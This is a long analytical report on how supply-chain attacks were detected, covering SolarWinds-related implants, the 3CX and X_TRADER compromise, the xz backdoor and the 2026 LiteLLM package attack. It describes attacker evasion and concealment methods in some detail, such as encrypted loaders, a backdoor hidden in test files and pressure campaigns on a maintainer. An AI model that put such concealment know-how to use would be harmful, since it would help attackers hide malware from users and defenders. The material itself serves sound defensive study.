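Searching for SUNBURST's domain or file hashes would not have found GoldMax. The attackers tailored it to each network, using different encryption keys, file names and command codes, and named it after software already on the machine. They often bought its domains from resellers so that the registration dates looked old. The malware could also mix its messages with up to four decoy requests. Microsoft (2021) says GoldMax escaped notice even during the first investigations of some victims' networks.

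Investigators found Sunshuttle because they went back to networks they already knew the group had entered. Security Affairs' *Sunshuttle, the fourth malware allegedly linked to SolarWinds hack* reports that FireEye also found a sample that had been uploaded to a scanning service. Although the attackers tailored the copies, they compiled every version Microsoft examined with the same release of the Go programming language's tools, from a folder with the same name.

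Unit 42 examined a sample of TEARDROP, a program the SolarWinds attackers used to load other malware, and found a previously unreported server name in it. The attackers had apparently controlled that domain since December 2019, so defenders could search a year of old logs for it. The attackers also got the security certificates for the websites on Unit 42's list from one issuer, but this was not useful in the same way because a vast number of legitimate sites use that issuer.

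By late May 2021, Microsoft had listed seven newly identified pieces of the group's malware. It found three itself, and FireEye, CrowdStrike, Symantec and Volexity each found one.

### Victims reached without Orion

On 19 December CISA said it was investigating break-ins at organisations where nobody had found a compromised Orion server, but where login tokens had been misused in a way that matched the group's methods. Many organisations have a server that issues signed tokens, which outside services such as cloud email accept as proof of an employee's identity. An attacker who steals the signing certificate can forge a token for any employee without a password or a second login check.

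In January 2021 CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, said about 30% of the victims linked to the campaign had no direct connection to SolarWinds, according to ChannelE2E. An organisation that searched only for the Orion file would have missed such break-ins.

Malwarebytes, an American maker of security software, announced in 2021 that it was a victim of the same attackers, although it did not use SolarWinds' products. On 15 December 2020, two days after FireEye's announcement, Microsoft had warned it about activity that matched the group's known methods, involving an application with access to its Microsoft 365 email. The attackers had used a dormant email protection product to read some internal emails, according to Security Affairs' *Malwarebytes's email systems hacked by SolarWinds attackers*. It is unclear how long they had been doing so. Microsoft could spot them quickly because it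 runs the email service and can compare activity across many customers.

Microsoft also alerted Mimecast, an email security company, which announced in January that attackers had obtained a certificate connecting some of its products to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Mimecast later said the attackers had entered through Orion. Even customers who did not run Orion were at risk, because the certificate could give the attackers access to their email through a supplier they trusted. Mimecast said the attackers had targeted only a handful of customers. It is also unclear how long the attackers had held the certificate.

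The oldest traces came from CrowdStrike's investigations of a campaign it calls StellarParticle, published in January 2022. CrowdStrike found a Linux version of GoldMax and a previously unknown implant, TrailBlazer, that the group had been using since mid-2019. According to Cyware's *StellarParticle Campaign*, both implants had gone undetected for two years. The Linux GoldMax was presumably easier to recognise once Microsoft and FireEye had described the Windows version. According to Glexia, which republishes MITRE's catalogue, the attackers started the Linux version with a command that keeps a program running after the user logs out.

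SolarWinds shipped the first update containing SUNBURST in 2020, so implants from mid-2019 must have arrived some other way. A victim that removed SUNBURST and stopped looking could have left the attackers an older way in. In May 2021, SolarWinds' chief executive disclosed that the company had also moved back the date of its own break-in, from September 2019 to January 2019.

### Searching for similar code

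Kaspersky had shown in 2019 that finding one supply-chain compromise could lead to others. After discovering the ShadowHammer backdoor in ASUS's update tool, it searched for other signed programs with similar hidden code. It found altered games from Asian developers, including Electronics Extreme in Thailand and Zepetto in South Korea. One clue was that the code used a similar calculation to find the Windows functions it needed. ESET had reported compromised games from Asian companies about two weeks before ShadowHammer became public. It is less certain how long players had been receiving the altered games.

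Researchers can keep detecting attackers by their code for years. In June 2024, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found ShadowPad, the backdoor from the NetSarang case, at a South Asian government body that provides IT services. They used features of that sample to find others, then searched network records and their own telemetry. They identified more than 70 victims of activity between July 2024 and March 2025 (SentinelOne's *Follow the Smoke*).

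Similar code is weaker evidence of who is responsible. In January 2021 Kaspersky reported that SUNBURST resembled malware used by Turla, a group that Estonia links to Russia's domestic security service. Governments later blamed the SolarWinds attack on Russia's foreign intelligence service. Groups can copy, buy or share code, or deliberately imitate another group's.

### What a clean search rules out

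Most of these finds depended on an earlier discovery. Investigators recognised GoldMax, the intruder at Malwarebytes and the StellarParticle implants as the same group's work because FireEye had already exposed that group, which it did because of one alert about a phone. Counting each find as a separate success would exaggerate how often defenders catch a patient attacker without such a lead.

SUPERNOVA is a partial exception. The group behind it apparently shared no tools or servers with the SUNBURST group, but both attacked Orion, and Orion servers were getting an unusual amount of attention that winter. Secureworks had also caught the November intruder without FireEye's help. If the SUPERNOVA group had hidden its backdoor in another company's software, the search for SUNBURST would have given nobody a reason to look there.

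A search that finds nothing should therefore reassure an organisation only about the attacker it searched for. Suppose an organisation thinks there is a 10% chance that the known group is in its network, a 10% chance that an unknown group is, and an 80% chance that neither is. Its search would find the known group nine times out of ten if it were present, but would never find the unknown group. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the known group is present falls to about 1%. The chance that the unknown group is present rises slightly, to about 11%, because the known group's presence is now less likely.

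## 2023: 3CX and the alarms taken for false positives

3CX sells software for making phone calls over the internet and claims more than 600,000 customer companies and 12 million daily users. In March 2023, customers reported that a security product was blocking its desktop app. 3CX ran the app through VirusTotal, which flagged nothing, and concluded that the alarm was a mistake. But hackers linked to North Korea had put a backdoor in the app, and 3CX had signed the app and sent it out as an update.

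### The week of 22 March

One malicious copy of the app has a signature dated 3 March 2023, made with 3CX's usual certificate, according to BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023). SentinelOne later found that the first attempted infection among its customers was on 8 March, according to IT Supply Chain's *SmoothOperator* (2023). Hegde, Shivtarkar and Nandanwar's *3CX Supply Chain Attack Campaign* (2023) puts the first infections earlier, in February.

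On Wednesday 22 March SentinelOne's endpoint detection began flagging the app at many customers and quarantining it by default (SentinelOne, 2023). The same day a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other antivirus products were doing the same. Goodin (2023) reconstructed the discussion in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*. The alert listed shellcode (a small piece of code that attackers typically load straight into memory) and code injected into another program's memory. Other SentinelOne users, all running the same new Windows version of the app, had the same alert. They soon decided that SentinelOne was wrong and made exceptions to let the app run. More reports followed on Friday, Monday and Tuesday.

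On Tuesday 28 March one user wrote that he had applied the same "fixes" but wanted an answer from 3CX or SentinelOne, because "I do not like defaulting to trust". Minutes later 3CX's support staff joined the discussion for the first time and told customers to ask SentinelOne. A customer replied that 3CX could itself contact SentinelOne and settle the question for everyone. The support representative answered that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and that "it's not exactly our place to comment on it".

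CrowdStrike published its warning on Reddit on 29 March, at about 11:10 a.m. US Eastern time. Half an hour later a worried partner contacted the security company Huntress (2023) about it. CrowdStrike (2023) had seen the signed app contact attackers' servers and install a second stage, and in a few cases the attackers were typing commands themselves. SentinelOne and Sophos, another security company, published warnings the same day. According to Tenable, the malicious installers stayed on 3CX's website until that evening. 3CX confirmed the compromise on 30 March.

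Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, explained the delay in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. He said he had seen an alert the week before, but security products flag internet phone apps "quite frequently", and no engine on VirusTotal had flagged this one. The company checked again a few days later with the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). Galea admitted that 3CX should have acted sooner. Yet he wrote in a forum post that the company had received the report on the evening of 29 March (ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*), although posts about the problem had been appearing on its own forum for a week.

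### Why SentinelOne raised an alarm and VirusTotal did not

As with CCleaner, products that watched the program's behaviour caught what scans for known malware missed. Huntress's analysis of the Windows version shows why:

1. The signed app starts and loads a library called ffmpeg.dll, which the attackers had altered.
2. The library opens a second file, d3dcompiler_47.dll, and finds encrypted code hidden inside it.
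3. It decrypts this code, marks the memory holding it as executable, and runs it.
4. The hidden program waits seven days.
5. It downloads an icon from a GitHub page. The icon is a valid image with an encrypted server address added at the end.
6. It contacts that server, which can send further malware.

Searches for known malware had little to match, because the altered files were new and the harmful code stayed encrypted until the third step. According to BTW Media, the second file kept a valid Microsoft signature because the attackers had added their data after the signed part. 3CX's scan before release found nothing, and neither did Apple's malware check of the Mac version. Behavioural detection could react to the third step without any earlier record of the files.

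VirusTotal reports the verdicts of other companies' products, and its *False Positive Contacts* warns that "0/60 doesn't always mean good". 3CX's second check repeated the first, so it added very little. The attackers had put their code in libraries beside the main program, so a scan of the main program alone could have missed it. Galea did not say which files the company uploaded.

Huntress noticed that the seven-day wait matched the week between the first forum post and CrowdStrike's warning. The wait may explain why some users had seen nothing suspicious, and why the network traffic CrowdStrike described was noticed later than the shellcode. But it can't explain the whole delay, because machines infected on 8 March could have started contacting GitHub on 15 March, and the forum alerts were about code loading, which happens before the wait. One user triggered the alert again just by downloading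 the installer.

### Why a false positive was a reasonable first guess

Business software often does things that malware also does, such as updating itself, running code from memory and opening network connections. Each new version also contains files that security products have not seen. In *Screenconnect installer flagged by SentinelOne*, users of ScreenConnect, a program for remote technical support, complained that SentinelOne was blocking its newest installer, and some made exceptions for it. In *Has something changed with the Desktop Central Agent Service regarding patch mgmt*, administrators described ordinary updates setting off SentinelOne's behavioural engine. TEHTRIS, a French security company, complained in *False positive VirusTotal* that an antivirus engine on VirusTotal was wrongly flagging its product.

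Palo Alto Networks' endpoint detection, Cortex XDR, also blocked the 3CX app. One customer complained that the block had "demolished" its call center for a day, and some customers overrode it. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) admits that the company's researchers needed almost a day to work out what the product had detected, because thousands of legitimate applications load code in the same way. The article advertises the product, but this admission is credible because it does not flatter the company.

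An example with invented numbers shows how much weight a supplier should give one alert. Suppose that one new release in 10,000 contains a backdoor, and that a security product flags half of the malicious releases and 1% of the clean ones. Among 40,000 releases, it would flag two of the four malicious ones and about 400 clean ones, so an alert would be right about 0.5% of the time. More reports from customers with the same product would hardly change this, because the same rule would be flagging the same file. If a second product with the same detection rates but unrelated errors also flagged the release, the chance of a backdoor would rise to about 20%. The release would still probably be clean, but a sensible supplier would not ignore the alerts.

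The customers in the forum thread all used SentinelOne, and the first of them had asked whether other products were reacting. At least one other product was blocking shellcode from the 3CX app. Palo Alto Networks later counted 127 customers at which its Cortex XDR had done so between 9 and 30 March, according to BTW Media. 3CX could have learned that other products were reacting by asking a few security companies or its other customers. It could also have compared the libraries in the flagged version with the copies it had meant to ship.

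Investigating would have taken 3CX some staff time, while customers who blocked the app lost the use of their phones. Huntress sent 2,783 incident reports about known malicious copies but didn't automatically disconnect the machines, because this could have taken phone systems offline. An administrator whose call center had gone silent had good reason to make an exception for a signed program from a familiar supplier. Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* (2023) advised against exceptions for these alerts, but only after CrowdStrike's warning.

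In its later guidelines, 3CX conceded that its handling of alerts had "needed significant improvement". It opened a forum for security alerts, promised to monitor it day and night, and introduced public labels for the status of each case. The guidelines still tell customers to contact their antivirus company first. In one later case, *False positive EDR System Alert*, staff marked an alert as a false positive because the customer had sent no further information and nobody else had reported anything similar. An alert from the first customer to notice a real attack could be marked as a false positive for the same reasons.

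### From 3CX back to X_TRADER

Galea at first blamed an infected "upstream library", a component from another supplier. The developers of FFmpeg, the media software that ffmpeg.dll is named after, replied that they publish only source code, not compiled files, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant*. Mandiant, which 3CX had hired, announced on 20 April how the attackers had actually got in.

In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a program for trading futures, on a personal computer. The installer came from the website of the program's maker, Trading Technologies, and had the company's valid signature, but it contained a backdoor. The attackers stole the employee's work password and logged in to 3CX's VPN two days after infecting the computer, according to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*. They moved through the network with a tool named after part of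 Microsoft's antivirus software, and eventually reached the build systems for both the Windows and Mac apps.

Trading Technologies retired X_TRADER in April 2020, but in November 2021 the attackers signed an altered version with the company's certificate and put it on the company's website, where it stayed until August 2022. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that the company counted 97 people who had downloaded it. The company objected that 3CX was not its customer and that nobody had any reason to download a discontinued program. It also said it had switched off everything that ran the program, which made it hard to find out what had happened.

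In February 2022, Google's security researchers discovered that North Korean hackers had planted code on the Trading Technologies website to attack visitors. The researchers apparently didn't know that the site was also offering the altered installer. Checking the site's downloads then might have stopped the attack before it reached 3CX, depending on when the employee installed X_TRADER.

The day after Mandiant's announcement, the security company Symantec reported traces of the altered program at four more organisations. Two were in the energy sector, one in the United States and one in Europe, and the other two were in financial trading. Symantec dated the infections to between September and November 2022, after the download had disappeared, so these organisations may have installed the program weeks or months after downloading it. Symantec did not know whether the attackers had done anything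 in the victims' networks.

### Months at the supplier, a week on the forum

The table counts to CrowdStrike's warning of 29 March 2023 for 3CX, and to 11 April 2023, when Mandiant informed Trading Technologies, for X_TRADER.

| Measure | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 3CX, dwell time | 28 July 2022, the latest date for the first VPN login if the employee was one of the 97 and installed X_TRADER at once | At least 244 |
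| 3CX, exposure time | 8 March 2023, SentinelOne's first recorded infection attempt | 21 |
| 3CX, recognition gap | 22 March 2023, the first forum post | 7 |
| 3CX, recognition gap | 9 March 2023, the first block that Palo Alto Networks counted | 20 |
| X_TRADER, exposure time | 1 November 2021, the start of the period in which people downloaded it | 526 |

The dwell time is uncertain because neither 3CX nor Mandiant has published the date of the first login. It could be shorter than 244 days if the employee waited to install the program, as Symantec's customers may have done. BlackBerry (2023) initially estimated that the operation had begun in early autumn 2022. The commonly cited week covers only the public part of the recognition gap. BlackBerry wrote that users were reporting alerts by mid-March and that most of them assumed these were false positives.

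Behavioural security products blocked the app on some machines within days of the first known infections. Finding out why took longer, even for the security companies. SentinelOne's software had been blocking the app for about a week before the company actively investigated, although it could compare alerts from many customers and did not have to rely on a forum.

The customers who questioned the alarm kept the discussion going, but nothing suggests that they led CrowdStrike to the attack. CrowdStrike says it observed the malicious activity itself. Even the user who disliked defaulting to trust had already made an exception. Customers' choices had more effect on the damage, since an exception could let the malware contact its server. The attackers then chose very few machines for further attack. Kaspersky found one of their later backdoors on fewer than ten of the machines it could observe,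 some of them at cryptocurrency companies.

Several security companies were already blocking the app, so another would probably have exposed the attack soon if CrowdStrike had not. The discovery therefore depended less on luck than FireEye's discovery of SUNBURST, but the attackers also made it easier. They ran shellcode on machines where security products were watching for it, and CrowdStrike recognised their encryption key and message format from a separate 7 March campaign. If they had avoided security products as carefully as the SUNBURST attackers did, SentinelOne might have had nothing to flag on 22 March.

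## 2021 to 2024: the xz backdoor and the slow login

A database developer found the next backdoor while measuring something else. It was in xz, a set of file-compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. As with event-stream, a tired maintainer had shared control with a helpful volunteer, but this volunteer had worked on the project for more than two years before attacking.

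### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz format with others between 2005 and 2008 and was still maintaining the software, unpaid, in 2021. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, and they look fine in hindsight.

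In April 2022 strangers began to complain on the project's mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" objected that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, and in June wrote that nothing would progress until xz had a new maintainer. "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin answered on 8 June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer.

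Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. The pressure may only have hurried a decision Collin was already considering. He had written on 19 May, before most of the complaints, that Tan might get a bigger role. The complaints also looked ordinary. Andres Freund, who found the backdoor and has long helped run the PostgreSQL database project, told the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that he had seen people with long-established addresses behave worse.

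Tan could change the code directly by 30 December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Several later changes helped prepare the attack:

- In March 2023 Tan redirected reports from oss-fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed data to open-source programs and reports the crashes. Reports about xz now went to Tan.
- In June "Hans Jansen", who has no other known existence online, contributed a speed improvement. It used a Linux feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function while a program is starting. The backdoor later got in through this feature.
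- In July Tan switched the feature off in oss-fuzz's tests, citing a technical conflict.
- In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a service where Tan could edit it.

Each change had a plausible innocent purpose, and Cox acknowledges that some may have been innocent. On 24 February 2024 Tan published version 5.6.0, the first malicious release, 848 days after the first patch.

### Where the attackers put the code

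Most Linux users get xz from a distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, which builds programs from thousands of projects and publishes them as packages. The attackers split their code between two places so that neither part alone would reveal the attack.

Most of the backdoor's code was in the public repository, disguised as test files. Compression programs are tested on damaged and unusual files, which people can't read as text. Long before Tan arrived, the project's notes had explained that many of its test files had no better source code than the files themselves.

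The other part was a build script. Tan put an altered version into the release archive, the bundle of source files that distributions download, but not into the repository. When a distribution built its xz package, the script unpacked the hidden code from the test files and added it to liblzma. It did this only for certain kinds of packages. Freund thought this restriction was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

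Anyone who compared the archive with the repository could have seen the extra script, but they would also have seen many legitimate differences, because such archives normally contain generated files. In a thread on PostgreSQL's developer mailing list called *Security lessons from liblzma*, Freund (2024) said packagers would probably have noticed the script if earlier archives had matched the repository exactly. Tan also told users to ignore the archives GitHub makes automatically from the repository, which were clean. Checking signatures could not expose the script, because Tan was the person entitled to sign the archives.

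The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a server remotely. The original sshd doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, which starts and supervises a system's services, when sshd was ready. The library they used for this loaded liblzma. Once inside sshd, the backdoor substituted its own code for a function that checks login keys.

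A few days after the attack became public, researchers worked out that only the holder of a particular private key could use the backdoor, which let them run any command without logging in. For everyone else, logins worked normally. Like Webmin's backdoor, it started no network connections of its own. It also switched itself off when somebody started sshd from an ordinary terminal or under some debugging tools.

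### The errors that Tan explained away

The first warnings came within days from Valgrind, a tool that reports when a program misuses memory. Freund's automated tests of PostgreSQL began to fail around 27 February. He started to investigate but could not work out the disguised build process in the time he had, so he suppressed the warning and hoped that a new version would fix it.

On 4 March Fedora, the distribution that Red Hat sponsors, had the same problem. Red Hat's *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024) records that Richard Jones, who worked on Fedora's xz package, couldn't reproduce the error that morning but had seen it in another project by the afternoon. The trace pointed to a function in liblzma that appeared only to identify the computer's processor but was the backdoor's entry point. Jones was not sure what was wrong, but he found a temporary workaround.

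Tan had been emailing Jones since 27 February to get the new version into Fedora, and Jones later quoted Tan's praise for its "great new features". On 8 March Tan made a change and claimed it fixed the Valgrind errors. Cox calls this change an effective misdirection. The next day Tan replaced the two test files that contained the attack, saying that the old ones came from random data and the new ones would be easier to reproduce. The new files were the real fix, and Tan released them that day in version 5.6.1.

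3CX's customers had struggled to get their supplier to look at an alarm, but the xz project responded to Fedora within days, and the errors had a believable explanation. The engineers had reported the errors, as they should with a suspected programming error, and the attackers used those reports to improve the backdoor.

Gentoo, another distribution, began to see crashes on 24 February, which Cox attributes to an ordinary bug in Jansen's speed improvement to xz. That bug made it easier to believe that the Valgrind errors were also a mistake.

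### How Freund found the backdoor

Many reports say that Freund noticed a slow login. Morphy and Franco, in *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor found in widely*, used utility, describe a delay of 600 milliseconds as his starting point. Freund corrected this in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). He had first seen high processor use and measured the delay only later. His own accounts give this order:

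1. In late March Freund, who works at Microsoft, was testing a colleague's change to PostgreSQL. He wanted to know whether it cost 1 or 2 percent in speed, but his measurements varied too much, so he checked what else the machine was doing.
2. The sshd program was using a surprising amount of processor time. Automated scanners on the internet were trying to log in with wrong user names, which sshd should reject almost for free.
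3. He ran a profiler, a tool that shows which code is taking the time. It pointed to liblzma, but could not name the function. A login has no reason to compress anything.
4. He remembered the Valgrind errors, which had involved the same library.
5. He tried to reproduce the problem by starting sshd himself, and it disappeared. Once he had worked out how to keep the backdoor active, a failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. The half-second delay then gave him a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was running.
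6. He rebuilt the library from the repository, and the problem disappeared again. He concluded that somebody had compromised Debian's package, until he found the same script in the xz project's own release archives.

Freund then found that Tan had added the test files over several days, so a brief theft of Tan's account was unlikely. He would normally have told the project's security contact next, but that was also Tan. Instead, he wrote privately to Debian's security team and to a list that several distributions share. On 28 March Tan added a notice to a sister project asking people to report security problems privately. Freund published his findings the next day in a message that Gaynor (2024) quotes in full in a reply.

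The public warning came 34 days after the first malicious release and 882 days after Tan's first patch. It also came 25 days after the Fedora report and about 31 days after Freund's own failed tests, two early signs that were not recognized at the time.

Freund's first explanation, in a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024) at the Linux news site LWN, ended: "Really required a lot of coincidences." He described these, there and in later interviews and posts:

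- He needed a nearly idle machine that day. With a web browser open, he would probably not have noticed the extra processor use.
- To steady his measurements, he had switched off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor. This made the bursts of activity last longer.
- He ran Debian's "unstable" version, which receives new packages first, to catch unrelated problems early.
- The Valgrind errors appeared only because of a build setting that he had once chosen for a reason he no longer remembered. This detail comes from a forum post, *Don’t forget all of this was discovered because ssh was running* 0.5 seconds slower, which paraphrases his account.
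- He had seen those errors a few weeks earlier. Without them, he wasn't sure he would have investigated the processor use far enough.

### How close it came to ordinary servers

| Distribution | How far the malicious versions had got by 29 March |
|---|---|
| Debian | "Unstable" since 26 February and "testing" since 5 March, but not the stable release |
| Fedora | The development version, Rawhide, and the beta of Fedora 40 |
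| openSUSE | Tumbleweed, which receives new versions continuously |
| Kali | Systems updated from 26 March |
| Ubuntu | Tan asked for version 5.6.1 on 28 March |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux | Not affected |

Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* says the discovery came weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux. That estimate is too short for Debian's stable version, because the next one did not come out until August 2025. But Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 both came out in April 2024, within four weeks of Freund's warning. Ubuntu supports 24.04 for years, and many companies run it on servers. It is unknown whether Ubuntu would have accepted Tan's request so close to the release.

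On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. This would have closed the route into sshd on systems with the new version. Freund thinks the attackers released the backdoor before it was ready because they expected to lose that route. Developers had discussed the idea publicly since January, so the timing fits, but nobody has confirmed the motive.

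### Was it luck?

Many commentators called the discovery an accident. The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund had spotted the backdoor "inadvertently". The best evidence for this view is that he had failed to find it in February, when, as he pointed out, he had the same skills and a direct warning but gave up. Fedora's engineers had the same warning. Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who studied the backdoor, thought most malware specialists would probably not have worked out what was going on.

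The delay that exposed the backdoor was also avoidable. The attackers had disguised the names of the functions they were looking for, and comparing names in that form took hundreds of milliseconds. Freund said that with less disguise the delay would have been too short for him to notice. The attackers could also have postponed most of this work until after sshd had started.

Some of the credit for the discovery may belong to open source. Bryan Cantrill, who hosts Oxide and Friends and admits to a bias in favour of openness, argued that the attack had to be so sophisticated because the code was public. An insider at a closed-source supplier could have put undisguised code into a private repository. The xz attackers had to hide their code from anyone who cared to look, and hiding it made it slower. People who run unfinished distributions also expect to find faults, and Freund found this one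 in a version meant for testing, before most servers had the code.

Freund also needed no one's permission to investigate. With the source code, build tools and project history, he could build the library himself, compare the archive with the repository, and see who had added each file. He needed only a few days. In 2020, Volexity had correctly suspected a SolarWinds server but could not explain the infection. Freund (2024) wrote in a follow-up message that many others had helped before he published. One of them, Florian Weimer, had isolated the injected code. After Freund published, distributions could simply return to an older version.

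Red Hat concluded that the episode showed the open-source community's strength. It had reason to prefer this reading because it sells open-source software and had distributed the malicious version through Fedora. But its evidence is sound. The code had reached only a few leading-edge distributions, and Red Hat saw no sign that anyone had used it to tamper with the affected systems. Freund also said that people had caught a few other attempts to add backdoors to open-source projects over the years, and at an earlier stage.

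The two views differ most over what would have happened without Freund. The backdoor would have become more noticeable as it spread. On a server that rejects 10,000 automated logins a day, an extra half second per login adds up to about 83 minutes of processor time a day, which a company with thousands of servers might well question. But its engineers would probably have reported it to the maintainers as a performance fault in xz. Tan had answered the Valgrind reports with a better-hidden version within a week and could have done so again.

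Someone else would therefore have had to read the code instead of waiting for a fix. Suppose 2,000 developers run unfinished distributions on machines they watch closely, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tracing such a fault to its source within a month. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the figure falls to about 2%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The 34 days before Freund's warning are weak evidence for the lower one, because the Valgrind errors gave several capable people a starting point and none of them reached the source.

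Freund's curiosity also came partly from his work on operating systems, libraries and databases, where much of his job was to ask why a computer was slower than it should be. An employer or project can encourage that habit. The day after the announcement, Mark W. (2024) wrote to Valgrind's mailing list to urge people to investigate every memory error the tool reports. Preventive work helped too. The developers who wanted to cut systemd's dependence on liblzma knew of no attack, but if Freund is right that the attackers were in a hurry, the proposal made them release a slow backdoor.

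### The search for other takeovers

Investigators first had to find out what else Tan had done to xz. Cox lists a typo, committed on 28 February, that stopped the xz command from using a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. It was unrelated to sshd, so it may have been preparation for a different attack. Roccia noted that version 5.6.1 also looked for extra files with a particular signature, which might have let the attackers add new functions later. On 20 March Collin had proposed listing Tan as a maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm, but the position would have made it easier for Tan to send changes to the kernel.

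Some traces of Tan's involvement were only embarrassing. According to a later Red Hat issue report, the development version of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 still used a clean xz release, 5.4.6, signed with Tan's key, and still included that key under Tan's name. Two other operating systems, Arch Linux and Haiku, switched to building xz from the project's repository instead of its release archives.

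In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation warned that the xz attack, in which other accounts had supported Tan, might not be an isolated case. OpenJS had received similar emails under different names, urging it to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The writers wanted to become maintainers although they had contributed little. OpenJS gave them no access, and it saw a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects that it did not host. The warning did not show that these people worked with Tan or had malicious code ready.

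These approaches were much cruder than Tan's. A demand for control from a near stranger is easy to refuse, but Tan had done useful work first and let others make the demands. Freund advises maintainers to treat pressure to give up control as a serious warning sign, though this would not catch an attacker patient enough to wait for an invitation.

Freund also thinks an effort of this size probably began in several projects at once. Once the attackers controlled xz, which gave them a way into sshd, they could have abandoned the other projects. He doubts that anyone could now identify those attempts, because they would have left only a few helpful patches and the sort of rude emails that maintainers receive every week. One reply to Freund's Mastodon posts called it extremely likely that similar attacks had gone unnoticed before, but gave no example. Tan's identity also remains unproven. The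 long preparation led many people to suspect an intelligence agency. The false names and unused email addresses support that suspicion, but they have also left investigators with little to trace.

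## 2025 to 2026: packages caught in hours, update servers abused for months

The xz attackers spent more than two years on one project. Most of the attackers discovered in 2025 and 2026 worked faster, and there were many more of them. By the end of 2025, Kaspersky had counted nearly 19,500 malicious packages in open-source projects, 37% more than a year earlier (Techzine, *Popular Daemon Tools utility exploited in supply chain attack*, 2026). According to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a few famous cases, including SolarWinds and 3CX, had for years shaped the industry's thinking about supply-chain compromises.

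Defenders recognised many of the recent malicious releases within minutes or hours. Most of those releases stole passwords and keys from every machine they reached. Attackers who altered what a supplier's own server sent out, but only for a few customers or a few minutes, went undetected for months.

### A failed build and a frozen laptop

In September 2025 an attacker took over the account of the developer who maintained chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages that an enormous number of projects depend on, and published malicious versions. The added code redirected cryptocurrency payments in web browsers. It also called a function that older versions of Node.js don't have, which made an automated build fail at one company. A failed build blocks releases, so the developers opened the file to find the cause and recognised the attack the same day. The event-stream attack had also come to light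 through a clash with one version of Node.js, but its users saw only a warning, which nobody followed up for three weeks.

The attack on LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies, was also discovered by luck. Developers download the package about 3 million times a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information*. The attackers got into its publishing system through a weakness in Trivy, a security scanner. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, discovered the malicious release on 24 March 2026 and published the full record of his investigation in the company's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*.

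| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | The attackers uploaded version 1.82.8 to PyPI |
| 10:58 | McMahon's code editor started a plugin that depends on LiteLLM and downloaded the new version |
| 11:07 | The malware began to install a backdoor that would survive a restart |
| 11:09 | McMahon forced the laptop to shut down, because about 11,000 Python processes had frozen it |
| 11:13 | He began to look for the cause with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant |
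| 11:40 | The assistant found the malicious file in the LiteLLM package |
| 11:58 | McMahon had confirmed that a fresh download contained the same file, and he emailed PyPI |
| 12:04 | He shared FutureSearch's warning on Reddit |

The laptop froze because of a mistake in the malware. The attackers had added a .pth file, which Python can run every time it starts. The file launched a second copy of Python to steal passwords and keys. That copy ran the file again and launched a third, and so on until the machine stopped responding. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, thought the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without this mistake.

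The processes were running encoded commands, and the assistant at first told McMahon that this was normal for Python tools, including itself, and "not malware". It later blamed a code editor update. But McMahon had photographed the list of processes before he shut the laptop down, and he typed in the beginning of the encoded text from the photograph. A search of his installed software for that text led to the file.

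The exposure time, from the upload to 11:40, was 48 minutes, and the recognition gap was about half an hour. FutureSearch gives 72 minutes "from first symptom to public disclosure", but that is the time since the upload. The laptop downloaded the package six minutes after the upload, so the time from first symptom to disclosure was at most 66 minutes. PyPI quarantined the package about 40 minutes after the report. By then developers had downloaded the malicious code more than 40,000 times.

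FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that version 1.82.7 was also malicious, so the full exposure may have been longer. It also reports that someone using the owner's account closed the public GitHub discussion of the attack, and that hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account.

LiteLLM's developers tag each release in their GitHub repository, but 1.82.8 had no tag because the attackers had uploaded it straight to PyPI. A program that compared PyPI releases with GitHub tags could have raised an alarm at 10:53, without a crash.

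### Scanners that needed no mistake

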